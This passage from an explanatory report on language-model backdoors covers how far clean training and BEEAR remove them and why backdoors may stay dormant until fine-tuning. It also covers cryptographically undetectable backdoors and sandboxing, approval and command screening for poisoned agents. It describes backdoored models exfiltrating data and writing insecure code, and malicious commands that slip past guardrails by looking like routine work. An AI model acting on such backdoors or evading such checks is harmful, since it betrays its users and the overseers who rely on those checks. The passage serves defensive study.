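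Language models respond to clean training much less predictably. It nearly removed some of the backdoors described in earlier sections, but others survived. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the *Sleeper Agents* set-up on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to insert the backdoor (the algorithm that updates the weights), and whether the researchers used chain-of-thought distillation, which trains a model on answers reached by reasoning but omits the reasoning. Distillation seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had found the opposite. A repair's success on one test model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

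Some newer methods try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *BEEAR* (2024), Zeng and colleagues search for a small change to the model's internal activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour on many prompts. They then train the model to behave safely despite that change, and repeat both steps. The search is similar to Neural Cleanse, but it adjusts activations, which can be changed gradually, instead of words. The method cut the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted during RLHF, and from 47% to 0% for one that made the model write insecure code.

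*BEEAR* needs access to the model's weights, as Pallakonda and colleagues note, and the defender has to decide which behaviour is unwanted. That is easy for answers to harmful requests but would be much harder for a preference between two brands, where either answer might be legitimate.

### Gone or dormant?

An attack success rate of zero after repair shows only that the tested triggers no longer work on the tested prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate backdoors in language models, so a repair aimed at one string might leave others working.

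Even a test with the right trigger can miss a backdoor that rarely activates. If 1,000 triggered prompts produce no malicious output, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that met the trigger 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of running the malicious command at least once.

A backdoor can also stay inactive until the model is trained further. The command-line backdoor described earlier emerged only after fine-tuning, and Krčo and colleagues cite a 2026 attack in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. A company could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate a backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work. It should therefore repeat its tests after every round of training.

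Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to detect. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this happened in *Sleeper Agents* when researchers trained the model against prompts that produced the bad behaviour. The model may have learned to respond only to the exact trigger.

Researchers who planted a backdoor themselves can run a stronger test of whether a repair removed it. They can retrain the repaired model on a few poisoned samples, count how many it takes to bring the backdoor back, and compare that with the number needed to plant it in a model that never had it. If the repaired model needs far fewer, some of the backdoor was still there. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test. If the developer knows when the poison entered training, going back to a checkpoint from before then and training again without the poisoned data is safer than repairing the model.

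### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes two ways to build them, each relying on a cryptographic assumption.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If small details of the input form a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the attacker's answer. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, and much of internet security relies on the same assumption. Someone who examined the network itself might still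 notice the signature check.

The second construction withstands even that inspection, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model. One kind starts with randomly drawn features and learns how much weight to give each. The attacker secretly draws the features from a slightly different distribution. To tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Seeing all the weights and training data doesn't help, because the data can be entirely clean.

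These attackers control the training. One builds a signature check into the model and the other chooses its random numbers, but someone who poisons a web page can do neither. A data poisoner has to rely on ordinary training to learn the rule from examples, and a signature check is probably far too complicated to learn that way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* found that models often fail to learn even a trigger made of ten strings. The 2022 result therefore means that no scanner can guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean, but not that backdoors planted through data are undetectable.

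### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

A company that can't be sure its model is clean can check the inputs. STRIP, a 2019 method for image classifiers, works much as SpeechGuard does for sound. It blends each input with other images and flags the input if the model's answer hardly changes. Wang and colleagues built a filter that instead flags images that strongly activate the same neurons as the reconstructed trigger. When set to flag 5% of clean images, it missed less than 2% of triggered ones in the four models trained on poisoned data. In the other two models, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

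Such filters are harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers vary anyway. They also leave the backdoor in the weights (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *BhashaGuard*), so any trigger that gets past the filter still works. If the trigger is an ordinary file path, blocking it would also block legitimate requests.

Checking what an agent does is more promising. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* observes that the agent must eventually execute a command, whatever the trigger is. The table shows how the paper's recommended measures would affect a planted command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

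| Measure | Effect on the planted command | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: the agent gets only the access its task needs | The script can reach fewer files and accounts | Misuse of the access the agent does need |
| Sandbox: the agent works in an isolated environment, here without open internet access | The download fails | Harmful code that someone later takes out of the sandbox |
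| Human approval for risky commands | A person can refuse it | Commands that look routine |
| Classifier that screens commands | It can block the command before it runs | Malicious commands that resemble normal work |

Human approval works best when it is required only for a few actions with serious consequences, such as the bank transfers that agents made after a poisoned speech model added a payment request to transcripts. A person who has to approve dozens of harmless commands an hour may stop reading them.

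Screening can fail when the malicious action looks like part of the agent's task. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2026 attack in which an agent sends out a user's information in what looks like an ordinary document search. Two commercial-style guardrail tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop it. Strictly limiting which servers the agent can contact should work better, because it doesn't depend on recognising the request as malicious. It would also stop the coding-agent backdoor that sends an attacker every command the user types, unless the attacker could use a permitted server.

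Insecure code is harder to contain. A coding agent can write a subtle vulnerability without running anything suspicious, and the harm comes when someone uses the program outside the sandbox. The company has to review and test the code as carefully as code from an unknown programmer.

A sandbox or an approval button doesn't protect users from biased advice, because the harm comes from the text itself rather than from a risky command. Poisoned data could, for example, lead a chatbot to recommend one printer brand or repeat a false claim about a vaccine. A check against a medical knowledge graph can catch some false claims, but most matters of opinion have no such reference. The company could compare the chatbot's answers with those of another developer's model, although both may have learned the bias from the same web pages.
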